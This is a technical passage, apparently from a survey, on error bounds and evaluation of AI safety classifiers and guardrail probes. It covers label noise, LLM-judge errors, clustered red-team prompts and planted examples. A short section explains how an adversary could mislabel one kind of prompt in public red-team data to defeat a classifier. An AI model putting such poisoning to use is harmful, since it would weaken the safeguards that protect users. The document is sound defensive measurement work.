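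In the experiments, which also account for the training data lost by holding examples out, the held-out bound became tighter than the compression bound when the held-out set was around 10% of Egida (about 79 examples) or OpenAI Moderation, or 1% of Aegis. With smaller held-out sets, the compression bound was tighter, by up to 0.27 on Egida. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other.

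Even a modest held-out set can give a tighter error bound than compression, as the study's own test results show. On Egida, the LoRA-GT adaptor for the larger Llama Guard misclassified 28 of 196 test examples. The exact upper limit on its error rate is 19%, half the 38.2% that the compression bound certifies. The LoRA adaptor, which has no usable compression certificate, made 22 errors on the same test set. Its limit is 18%, even after a correction for picking the best of six settings on those examples. On BeaverTails, with 33,396 test examples, the same calculation limits the error of every LoRA model to about 15%, below the best compression certificate of 16.9%.

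Those test examples were in addition to the training data, and a developer with very few labels may not be able to spare them. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, using samples of about 30 to 60 points from artificial one-dimensional problems and tuning the learning method separately for each bound. The binomial limit still gave the tightest guarantee, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing, but the classifier it certified had roughly twice the true error of the one trained for the PAC-Bayes bound. A developer who cares more about performance than about a tight guarantee might reasonably prefer the PAC-Bayes classifier.

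Using the certificate to choose between adaptors carries a similar risk. For the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, choosing by the tightest certificate gave an adaptor with a test error of 20.4%, while choosing by a 10% validation split gave one with 16.8%. The difference is seven errors on 196 test examples, and the averages across the four benchmarks were close (21.7% and 20.9%).

The compression bound is the better choice when labels are so scarce that setting aside about 80 would damage training, or when the developer has already trained on all its labelled data and can't label more. In most other cases, a held-out set gives a tighter bound, works with any adaptor and takes less effort.

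A prompt can also serve as a short description of a classifier. A system prompt written before seeing the sample adds no bits, but the length of one chosen using the sample counts towards the bound. If all tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000 are equally likely under the prior, a 100-token prompt takes about 1,700 bits, and with 792 examples and no errors the upper bound on the error rate is 78%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors for this reason.

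In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) generate 20 candidate prompts from training data. On separate data, they use the learn-then-test procedure with a Bonferroni correction to find the prompts that meet a cap on missed attacks, then choose the one that lets the most benign inputs through. The method needs only the judge's decisions, so it works for hosted models whose weights and scores are unavailable. In tests on prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in the input), the chosen prompts stayed within caps of 10%, 20% and 30% on new data, but in four of twelve settings no candidate qualified.

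### Where the assumptions enter

Lamb and colleagues define the true label as a fixed function of the prompt and response, and the training error in their bound counts disagreements with that function. The proof would also work for labels that vary at random, provided the sample's labels are generated in the same way as those that define the risk. If annotators mislabel examples, the certificate limits how often the classifier disagrees with the annotators rather than how often it is wrong. Egida uses the majority vote of five people, which reduces such mistakes but doesn't rule them out.

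The proof of this bound uses independence at the same step as the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. The bound also divides the penalty for description length by the number of examples, n, so a developer who counts related prompts as separate examples understates the penalty for a long description. Neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other, so Lotfi and colleagues used whole documents as their examples.

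The third assumption is in the definition of the risk. It refers to one distribution of prompts and one generator, the model that writes the responses, with its weights, system prompt and sampling settings all fixed. The distribution may contain jailbreaks, as Egida's does, but it must be the same in deployment. The BeaverTails certificates concern responses by Alpaca-7B. Those for Egida concern a mixture of ten open-weight models and don't carry over to any one of the ten. After a change of generator, the developer needs a labelled sample from the new distribution to recompute the certificate, though not a new adaptor. (Certificates over regions of activation space, as in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), do not depend on a distribution of prompts.)

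The prior also requires the developer to have fixed the base model independently of the sample. If a guardrail's original training data included the benchmark, the base model contains information about the labels, and the 80 bits understate what the model learned from them. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap. A developer who certifies with newly collected red-team data can rule it out.

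## Wrong labels: their effect on the bound and how to correct for it

When some labels are wrong, the bounds so far limit only how often a classifier disagrees with the recorded labels, not how often it is wrong under the policy. The gap between the two rates depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones.

Let λ be the share of prompts whose recorded label differs from the one the policy would give, and let O(f) be the share on which the recorded label and the classifier f are both wrong. With only two labels, f disagrees with the recorded label exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. The expected measured error is therefore

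R̃(f) = R(f) + λ − 2·O(f).

The term λ is the same for every candidate, so only the overlap O(f) can change their order.

### Random flips

In the mildest case, each label flips with the same probability ρ, whatever the prompt and its correct label. A classifier's errors then coincide with wrong labels only by chance, so O(f) = ρR(f) and

R̃(f) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) R(f).

If ρ is below one half, the expected measured error rises with the true error, so the best candidate still has the lowest expected measured error. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this as the reason ERM works under random flips.

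The differences between candidates shrink, however. At ρ = 0.15, a true difference of one percentage point becomes an expected difference of 0.7 points, while the sampling error does not shrink with it. The bound on excess risk therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ), as if the developer had only n(1 − 2ρ)² correctly labelled prompts. For the shortlist of 100, with 10,000 prompts, 95% confidence and all constants included:

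| Flip rate ρ | Bound on excess risk | Equivalent number of correctly labelled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 8,100 |
| 0.15 | 0.058 | 4,900 |
| 0.30 | 0.102 | 1,600 |
| 0.40 | 0.204 | 400 |

Random flips also pull every probability of harm towards one half, which narrows the margin from h to h(1 − 2ρ). The fast rate V/(nh) becomes V/(nh(1 − 2ρ)) for excess risk measured on noisy labels. Dividing by 1 − 2ρ again converts this to true excess risk, so the rate grows by a total factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 2.0 at ρ = 0.15. At that noise level, the bound for the 50-feature probe with h = 0.8, ignoring constants, rises from 0.0064 to 0.013, or from 0.037 to 0.067 with the logarithm included.

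The developer can choose a classifier without knowing ρ, but needs ρ to estimate the classifier's true error rate. If the true rate is 5% and ρ is 0.15, the expected measured rate is 18.5%, and solving the equation for R(f) recovers the 5%. If the developer wrongly believes that ρ is 0.17, the estimate is 2.3%, and with 0.13 it is 7.4%. Under this kind of noise, the developer can safely leave the measured rate uncorrected, because any upper limit below 50% on the measured error is also an upper limit on the true error, though a loose one.

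Order preservation applies to error counts, but training usually minimises a different loss. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a result by Long and Servedio that minimising a convex loss over linear scores can produce a classifier little better than guessing, even when the flips are random. The argument above carries over to a loss only if its values for the two labels have the same sum at every score. For logistic loss, the sum is 1.39 at a score of 0 and 5.01 at a score of 5, so flipped labels penalise confident scores. For the "unhinged" loss, 1 − ys, the sum is always 2. The earlier remedy of choosing among finished probes by held-out error counts still works.

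### When annotators miss harm more often than they invent it

Annotators may overlook a disguised attack more often than they mistake a harmless prompt for one. Suppose they mark 20% of harmful prompts as safe and 5% of safe prompts as harmful. A prompt with probability of harm η then has a recorded label of "harmful" with probability

0.05 × (1 − η) + 0.80 × η = 0.05 + 0.75η,

which exceeds one half only when η is above 0.6. However much data the developer collects, the best rule for the recorded labels lets through prompts that are 50% to 60% likely to be harmful.

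The same shift appears in the weights on the two errors. On a harmful prompt, a miss disagrees with the recorded label 80% of the time and a correct flag 20% of the time, so each miss adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the expected error count. Each false alarm adds 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A false alarm therefore counts one and a half times as much as a missed harm, which can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful. One classifier has misses on 1% of all prompts and false alarms on 4%, so its true error rate is 5%. Another has misses on 5% and false alarms on 1%, so its true error rate is 6%. Their expected error rates on the recorded labels are 16.7% and 16.4%, which puts the second classifier ahead despite its higher true error rate.

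Averaging the two error rates instead of counting errors avoids this. Let α be the share of prompts recorded as harmful that are really safe, and γ the share recorded as safe that are really harmful. If the flips depend only on the correct label, then

measured average = (α + γ)/2 + (1 − α − γ) × true average.

The developer can therefore still rank classifiers correctly by the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, even without knowing the flip rates. In the example, the measured averages are 15.5% and 16.2%, which are in the right order. This works only if the developer wants to minimise that average.

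The noise affects scores less than thresholds. The probability of a recorded "harmful" label, 0.05 + 0.75η, rises with η, so both quantities rank prompts in the same order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes this point for telescope data, where the ideal scores for clean and noisy labels give the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, and only the threshold needs correcting. Here the developer should flag a prompt when its estimated probability of a "harmful" label exceeds 0.425.

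Even a small share of harmful prompts mislabelled as benign can make a perfect classifier exceed a strict cap on false alarms. Suppose one in 500 prompts labelled benign is actually harmful. A perfect classifier flags only the harmful prompts in that group, so its measured false-alarm rate is 0.2%, twice a cap of 0.1%.

### Errors that depend on the prompt

Real annotators find some kinds of prompt harder than others. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, describe the effect of this with a quantity they call relative signal strength. Write η̃(x) for the probability that prompt x has a recorded label of "harmful". With two labels, the relative signal strength is

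M(x) = max{ (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), 0 }.

It is 1 where annotators make no mistakes and 1 − 2ρ under random flips. It is 0 where most recorded labels indicate the wrong decision.

Suppose M(x) exceeds some κ on all but a share ε of prompts. Where it does, a wrong decision that costs |2η(x) − 1| in true error costs more than κ times as much in measured error. On the remaining prompts, a wrong decision costs at most 1. Adding these up gives, for every classifier f,

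R(f) − R* ≤ ε + [ R̃(f) − R̃* ] / κ,

where R* and R̃* are the lowest possible error rates on correct and recorded labels.

The last term is an ordinary excess risk measured on recorded labels, so the earlier theory bounds it. Zhu and colleagues show that plain ERM, which ignores the noise, has an expected excess risk of at most ε plus a term of order √(V/n)/κ, up to logarithms. They also prove that no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee less than ε/2 plus a term of order 1/(κ√n). If annotators mislabel most examples of one kind of role-play prompt that makes up 4% of the population, and M is at least 0.7 elsewhere, the upper bound for the 50-feature probe is 0.04 + 0.10, ignoring constants and logarithms, and more data reduce only the second term.

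A single value of κ is hard to defend when the signal fades gradually near the difficult prompts. If the share of prompts with strength below κ grows in proportion to κ, the second term falls only as n^(−1/4). With a proportionality constant of 1, that term is about 0.53 in the running example, which is too large to be useful. The upper bounds also require the family to contain the best rule for the noisy labels, which is as doubtful for a linear probe as the earlier assumption about correct labels.

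Label noise can be uneven without changing the best possible rule. Zhu and colleagues show that the rule stays the same for every population only if, for each prompt, harmful and safe labels flip equally often and less than half the time, though the rate may differ between prompts. When a prompt's text fully determines its label, the rule also stays the same if annotators are right more than half the time on every kind of prompt. Diochnos shows that if the family contains a perfect classifier, ERM needs no more data against an adversary than against random flips, provided the adversary can choose which labels to flip only within a fixed share of examples, selected at random.

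Ignoring the noise can work well. Zhu and colleagues used a ten-class image dataset in which 40% of the human labels were wrong, and trained a linear classifier on features from a model that had learned without labels. It reached 95.7% accuracy. They estimate that a wrong class was the most likely label for at most about 4% of images. A network trained end to end on noisy labels overfitted them. Linear probes on a language model's activations resemble the method that worked, but the result may not carry over to problems with two classes, where wrong labels all fall on the one other class instead of being spread over as many as nine.

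### Mistakes that the classifier shares with the labels

Rankings are least reliable when one candidate makes the same mistakes as the labels. Suppose 8% of the labels are wrong. Classifier A has a true error rate of 10%, on prompts whose labels are all correct. Classifier B has a true error rate of 12%, including every prompt with a wrong label. The identity for measured error gives

A: 10% + 8% − 0 = 18%,
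B: 12% + 8% − 16% = 4%.

B is worse than A but appears far better, and more data from the same source would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. If the text determines every label, B also reaches the limit that Zhu and colleagues prove. The signal strength is 0 on the mislabelled 8% and 1 elsewhere, so the bound on B's true error is 8% + 4% = 12%, which is its actual value.

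Much less overlap is enough to reverse a close ranking. If A and B had true error rates of 5% and 6%, B would rank first once it shared over 0.5 points more of the label errors than A did. Without any assumption about the overlap, a measured error rate can differ from the true one by up to λ in either direction. The bound on excess risk therefore grows by 2λ. For the shortlist, it rises from 0.041 to 0.20 when λ is 8%.

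This can easily happen when a language model judge labels the data and a candidate classifier is a fine-tuned version of the same model. Both may miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar dialect, and the test then counts the classifier's miss as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of question answering, found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family, and underrated more accurate models. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of judge and model against correct answers.

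Switching to a judge from another company may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with models built for making decisions and found that their errors remained correlated across vendors. A panel of judges helps with mistakes that only some members make, but averaging cannot remove errors that all of them share (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026). Comparing judges with one another does not expose those errors either, because consistent shared mistakes produce no contradiction (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). For a comparison to be fair, a judge's error rates must be the same for every candidate, but they need not be low. Xu, Qi and colleagues state this condition for comparing image generators (*Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, 2026).

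Using one source of labels for both training and testing creates a similar problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI trained on over a million chunks of conversation. A language-model judge labelled both the training and test data. The probe detected 93.1% of the test chunks that the judge labelled harmful, but any mistake the probe learned from the judge counts as a success in this test. As a partly independent check, the team also replayed successful attacks that another company's judge had scored. In that replay, the estimated rate of successful attacks that went unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

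### Planted examples

So far the prompts have been genuine. Under malicious noise, an adversary replaces a share β of the examples with any prompts and labels it chooses. This could happen if a developer accepts red-team data from the public.

Kearns and Li proved that, except in trivial families, no method can guarantee an error rate below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 5%, the limit is 4.76%. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 5% of genuine traffic and the developer doesn't know whether it is harmful. The adversary uses all its examples to submit that kind of prompt with the wrong label. These make up 4.76% of the sample, and so do the genuine examples of that prompt (95.24% × 5%). The developer therefore sees as many "harmful" labels as "safe" ones for it and can only guess, and a wrong guess means errors on 5% of traffic.

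This limit holds however much data or computing power the developer has. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, also describes a general, computationally efficient method from Kearns and Li. The method tolerates planted examples at a rate of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples the original learner needs. For s = 10,000, that is about 0.1%.

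### What annotators disagree about

Nobody has a complete set of correct labels for safety data, so estimates of λ usually start from disagreement between annotators. If two annotators disagree on a share d of prompts, at least one of them is wrong on each of those prompts, so their average error rate is at least d/2. Disagreement sets no upper limit on the error rate, because it does not reveal mistakes that both annotators make.

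Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six university students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a common training set for safety classifiers. The new labels agreed with the originals on 72.5% of prompts. Another 15.2% of prompts changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. (The paper's text describes the 18.7% as a share of prompts originally marked safe. But 70.1% of the selected prompts were adversarial, and the two figures average to the overall 15.2% only if they are shares of all prompts in each group.)

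The 27.5% disagreement is not the error rate of WildGuardMix, because the team chose hard cases, keeping only prompts to which three classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The students were not always right either. On 225 prompts that more than one of them labelled, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.55. If the two labels were equally common, that corresponds to about 77.5% agreement, not much more than the students' agreement with the original labels. In one training experiment, replacing the original labels with the new ones raised the average F1 score, a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811, which suggests that the new labels are somewhat better.

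In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons. Each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the responses, so the pair's average error rate is at least 5–10% under any single policy. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expect human annotators to disagree more.

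High overall agreement can hide disagreement about harm when harm is rare. Mishra and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 78 pairs, which is 7% of all the pairs they labelled but 46% of the 171 that at least one of them marked as harmful. More detailed labels also leave more room for disagreement. In *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), annotators chose among four actions for requests and answers that often involved images, and their initial choices matched in 85.5% of 27,819 cases.

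Some of this disagreement comes from an unclear policy rather than label noise. Oesterling and colleagues examined DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Some raters mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy did not make clear whether that was acceptable. Until the developer settles that question, these conversations have no correct label, so their labels have no error rate.

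Raters may also interpret the policy the same way and still disagree about what is harmful. The developer then has to decide whose judgement defines the correct label. If the correct label is a randomly chosen rater's verdict, a 70–30 split means that η is 0.7, and the disagreement raises the Bayes risk and narrows the margin. If it is the majority's verdict, the minority's labels are errors.

Majority voting quickly reduces mistakes that annotators make independently. If each annotator mislabels 8% of examples, the majority label is wrong on 1.8% of them with three annotators and 0.5% with five. Voting has no effect on mistakes that all the annotators share because they misread the same instruction.

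Soft labels suit the random-rater definition. The developer records the shares of raters who marked the prompt as harmful and as harmless, and uses them to weight the training loss for the two labels. The expected loss is the same as with one randomly chosen rater, but the loss varies less from sample to sample. Soft labels do not correct mistakes, though. If 20% of raters misunderstood the task, their answers still go into the target.

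### Corrections that need the error rates

If flips depend only on the correct label and the developer knows how often they occur, an adjusted loss can remove their effect on average. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) sets out the version by Natarajan and colleagues. For prediction t and recorded label y, with −y denoting the other label, the adjusted loss is

ℓ̃(t, y) = [ (1 − ρ₋y) ℓ(t, y) − ρy ℓ(t, −y) ] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

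where ρy is the probability that a correct label y flips. For 0–1 loss, with 20% of harmful labels and 5% of safe labels flipped, it becomes:

| Classifier's decision | Recorded as harmful | Recorded as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | −0.27 | 1.07 |
| Let through | 1.27 | −0.07 |

A missed harmful prompt is labelled "harmful" 80% of the time and "safe" 20%, so its expected loss is 0.80 × 1.27 − 0.20 × 0.07 = 1, as it would be with correct labels. The corrected losses have a wider range, which makes the bound looser. For the shortlist, Hoeffding's inequality now gives 0.062 instead of 0.041.

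The correction depends on accurate flip rates. If it assumes that annotators miss 20% of harmful prompts but they miss 30%, the adjusted loss gives a missed harm only 0.73 times the weight of a false alarm. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) instead corrects the noise by reweighting examples, which works with any surrogate loss. It also estimates the flip rates from the noisy labels. For example, if annotators mark 5% of obviously harmless prompts as harmful, the estimated flip rate for safe prompts is 5%. This assumes that annotators make errors equally often on obvious and borderline prompts, which is unlikely for safety data.

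The same error rates can correct an estimate of how common harm is. Let q₁ be the share of harmful items that a judge marks as harmful, q₀ the share of safe items that it marks as safe, and p the share of all items that it marks as harmful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This becomes unstable when harm is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language-model judge decided whether two points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A safety judge with those error rates would mark 3.2% of harmless prompts as harmful. If it marked 3% of all traffic as harmful, the estimated share of harm would be negative. The 3.2% comes from only three mistakes, and its 95% interval runs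 from about 0.7% to 9%. The paper's intervals include this uncertainty. They also depend on an assumption, described in the paper as plausible but untested, that the judge's error rates were the same for a type of comparison missing from its calibration data.

To estimate a classifier's error rate, the developer can apply the formula separately to the prompts the classifier flags and the prompts it lets through. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both groups, so it fails when the judge and the classifier share mistakes. If the developer knows that 8% of labels are wrong and applies the correction for random flips to classifiers A and B above, the estimated error rates are 11.9% for A and −4.8% for B. An error rate can't be negative, so the assumption of random flips must be false, but B still ranks first.

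Bortolotti, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage*, use the inverse of a known table of flip rates to calibrate sets of possible labels so that they contain the correct label with a stated frequency. They too assume that flips depend only on the correct label, but acknowledge that this may hold only approximately in real data.

### A small expert audit

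A developer who does not trust any of these assumptions can pay experts to label a random sample of prompts and use it to correct the cheap labels. Write L for a classifier's loss on the expert label and L̃ for its loss on the cheap one. The estimated error rate is

(average of L̃ over all cheaply labelled prompts) + (average of L − L̃ over the audited prompts).

This method is called prediction-powered inference. If the experts' labels are correct and the audit is a random sample from the same population, its estimate is correct on average whatever mistakes the judge makes, including those it shares with the classifier.

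Suppose the developer audits 500 prompts in addition to the 10,000 with cheap labels. The expected estimate is 4% + 8% = 12% for B and 18% − 8% = 10% for A. The standard errors are 1.2 percentage points for B and 1.3 for A, hardly better than the 1.5 and 1.3 from the audit alone. If A and B never err on the same prompt, the standard error of their difference is 2.5 points, worse than the 2.1 from the audit alone, because the cheap labels are so misleading about which is better. The audit would show that B's apparent 14-point lead is false, but it could not reliably detect a true difference of two points.

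*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related estimator that first uses the human-labelled sample to predict the human label from the judge's score, so a judge whose scores predict poorly has less influence. A good judge can greatly reduce the number of expert labels needed. If only 1% of the judge's labels were wrong, combining them with an audit of 500 expert labels would estimate a 12% error rate about as precisely as 3,400 expert labels alone. However, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a result by Dorner and colleagues that, when the judge is no more capable than the model under evaluation, a small set of correct labels cannot in general replace an arbitrarily large one.

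To get a guarantee, which a standard error does not provide, the developer can ignore the cheap labels and use the exact binomial limit on the audited prompts. If a classifier fixed before the audit makes 50 errors on 500 independent prompts, its true error rate is at most 12.5%, at 95% confidence.

### Leaving out ambiguous prompts

Developers often drop prompts with doubtful labels. This can remove many label errors and widen the margin, but it also changes the population the bound applies to. Suppose 10% of prompts have a probability of harm between 40% and 60%, and the developer drops them all. The remaining prompts satisfy the margin condition with h = 0.2. If the chosen classifier has an error rate of 5% on those, its error rate in use is at least 8.5%, because any classifier is wrong on at least 40% of the dropped prompts.

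Under 0–1 loss, the dropped prompts add at most two percentage points to the excess risk, because a wrong decision on one of them raises the expected loss by at most 0.2 over the right one. They matter much more with the earlier weights of 99 for a missed harm and 1 for a false alarm, because the expected loss from letting one through is then at least 39 higher than from flagging it.

Reflection AI's probe illustrates the practice. Its judge works through a fixed graph of policy questions for each chunk. When an answer is uncertain, it either moves to more specific questions or follows both branches, and it labels the chunk only if all the outcomes it reaches agree. Alfano and colleagues leave the other chunks out of both the training loss and the evaluation, although the probe still receives them as context. The detection rate of 93.1% therefore applies only to chunks that the judge could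 label. In deployment the probe scores every chunk, and an alarm on an ambiguous one also interrupts the user. To convert the test results into rates for all traffic, a reader would need to know how many chunks the judge left unlabelled and how often the probe flags them. The probe flagged 0.56% of a separate set of 3,217 benign coding sessions, in which it monitored every token, but ordinary coding work probably contains few borderline requests.

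He and colleagues keep such cases in the data by giving them a separate label, "review". Annotators use it when a fact needed to decide whether the system may help is missing, or when a rule requires verification. About 15% of the requests in their test set have this label. The developer can then measure how well the classifier recognises these requests, but the deployed system also needs a way to ask for the missing information.

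## Related prompts: how many independent observations there are

The bounds assume independent prompts even when every label is correct. Red-team prompts that share a writer, a template or a conversation are related, even if nobody chose them in response to the classifier.

The running example's 10,000 prompts, in 200 groups of 50, are therefore worth between 200 and 10,000 independent observations.

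### The design effect

The intraclass correlation c is the correlation between a classifier's losses on two prompts from the same group. It equals the share of the losses' variance that comes from differences between groups. It is 1 if the classifier always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong, and 0 if its errors are no more alike within groups than across them.

To see how c affects precision, write σ² for the variance of a single loss and m for the group size. The variance of the sum of n losses contains n terms of σ² and n(m − 1) covariances of cσ², one for each ordered pair within a group. Dividing by n² gives

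Var(R̂) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)c).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)c is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that sample people by neighbourhood. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so 10,000 prompts give about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. For a classifier with a 5% error rate, this raises the standard error from 0.22 to 0.53 percentage points.

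| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.02 | 1.98 | 5,050 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 1,695 |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 637 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 |

Writing more variants of the same templates does little to increase the effective sample size. At c = 0.1, expanding each of the 200 groups from 50 prompts to 500 raises it only from 1,695 to 1,965, and no number of variants can raise it above 2,000. Spreading the original 10,000 prompts over 400 groups of 25 raises it to 2,941.

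### How strong the correlation is in practice

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups, for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem in several languages. On DROP, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, found an intraclass correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt.

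The probe study by Alfano and colleagues has the same structure. Its 1,041,072 labelled training chunks come from 52,387 conversations, about 20 chunks each. The test conversations fall into 3,619 groups of related conversations, and the team computed standard errors by resampling whole groups. Comparing those standard errors with the ones for independent chunks gives the approximate values in the last two rows:

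| Data | Observations | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 questions | 1.2 | 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 questions | 3.5 | 710 |
| DROP | 9,622 questions | 9.3 | 1,030 |
| Naming study | 2,400 answers | 5.9 | 407 |
| Probe study, detection rate | 25,004 harmful chunks | 10 | 2,600 |
| Probe study, false-alarm rate | 91,585 harmless chunks | 38 | 2,400 |

The probe study has more than three times as many harmless chunks as harmful ones, but the effective sample sizes of the two classes are about the same.

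Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a group. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a result from the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts at least one response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the rate per response because the card omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

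A developer can estimate the design effect by dividing the observed variance of the group averages by p(1 − p)/m, the variance expected if errors were independent. The averages should be of errors rather than flags, because flags can be correlated even when the classifier makes no mistakes. For example, if some groups are entirely harmful and the rest entirely harmless, a perfect classifier flags every prompt in the harmful groups and none in the others, so flags within a group have a correlation of 1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes this problem for repeated judgements by language models, and avoids it by computing the design effect separately for items with different correct answers. A developer can likewise compute one design effect for misses and another for false alarms.

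### Comparing two candidates

Comparing candidates on the same prompts also removes the noise from groups that are equally hard for all of them. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered every prompt, so it would have been wrong to enlarge the standard errors for comparisons between models by the design effect.

Two safety classifiers can still differ on whole groups of prompts. Suppose A and B disagree only on the prompts from ten templates, with A right on every prompt from seven of them and B right on every prompt from the other three. A makes 200 fewer errors in 10,000, a lead of two percentage points. If the prompts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 0.22 points, and the lead would be clear. Miller's formula for paired differences in groups gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The comparison effectively has only ten observations, seven of which favour A,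 and a fair coin gives at least seven heads in ten tosses about one time in six.

### From a variance to a guarantee

The design effect corrects a variance, but the earlier bounds limit the probability of a large deviation, which depends on more than the variance. Putting n = 1,695 into Hoeffding's inequality gives a deviation of 0.049 for the shortlist of 100, but no theorem justifies this substitution. Kaur makes the same point about putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula, and calls that substitution a first-order heuristic.

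A proof is available if the groups are independent of one another. Each group's average loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the 200 averages just as it did to 10,000 separate losses. For the shortlist at 95% confidence, the deviation is

√( ln(4,000) / 400 ) = 0.144,

instead of 0.020. The excess risk is then at most 0.29, so if the best candidate has an error rate of 5%, the chosen one could have 34%. This bound holds however strongly the prompts within a group depend on one another, and it is correspondingly pessimistic when c is small.

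Bernstein's inequality can use a limit on c. If the developer can justify c ≤ 0.1 for every candidate, the deviation is at most

√( ln(4,000) / (2 × 1,695) ) + ln(4,000) / (3 × 200) = 0.049 + 0.014 = 0.063.

The first term is the heuristic answer. The second depends on the number of groups and allows for rare groups on which a classifier fails completely. The sample can't establish a limit on c with certainty, but Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound needs only the observed variance of the group averages. For a candidate with a measured error rate of 5% and a design effect of 5.9, it gives 0.128, slightly better than 0.144.

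The choice of model matters even more for rare errors. The earlier test requires no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts. If the prompts are independent, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing. If they come in 60 groups of 50 with c = 0.1, the heuristic treats them as 508 independent prompts, which gives a 60% chance. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own error rate drawn from a beta distribution, and this gives 35%. If the classifier flags either all of a group or none of it, the chance is 94%. A guarantee that holds under any correlation within groups needs about 3,000 groups without a false alarm. For ordinary traffic, the developer can get close to this by taking one prompt from each of 3,000 unrelated users.

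### When groups overlap

Prompts often belong to more than one group. Suppose a developer combines each of 100 jailbreak wrappers with each of 100 harmful requests to make 10,000 prompts. Each prompt shares its wrapper with 99 others and its request with another 99, so the set cannot be divided into independent groups.

We can handle this case with a dependency graph, which has a point for every prompt and a line between any two prompts that may depend on each other. Usunier, Amini and Gallinari, in *Generalization error bounds for classifiers trained with interdependent data*, build the graph from independent ingredients, here the wrappers and requests, and join two examples if they share an ingredient. If we colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, prompts of one colour are independent. We can then split the total number of errors by colour into several totals, each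 over independent prompts.

Svante Janson used this decomposition in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables* to extend Hoeffding's inequality. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of the whole sum is at most a weighted average of exponentials, one for each colour, and the proof for independent data applies to each. The result is

P( R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²/χ),

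where χ is the fractional chromatic number, the smallest number of colours needed when a point may be split between several colours. The effective sample size is n/χ.

With 200 separate groups of 50, all the prompts in a group need different colours, but every group can reuse the same 50. So χ is 50 and n/χ is 200, the same count as before. For the wrappers and requests, 100 colours are necessary and sufficient, so the 10,000 prompts count as 100 observations. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, point out that χ is at most one more than the largest number of lines at any point. This bound is easier to work out than χ but can be loose. For the wrappers and requests it gives 199 colours, or about 50 observations.

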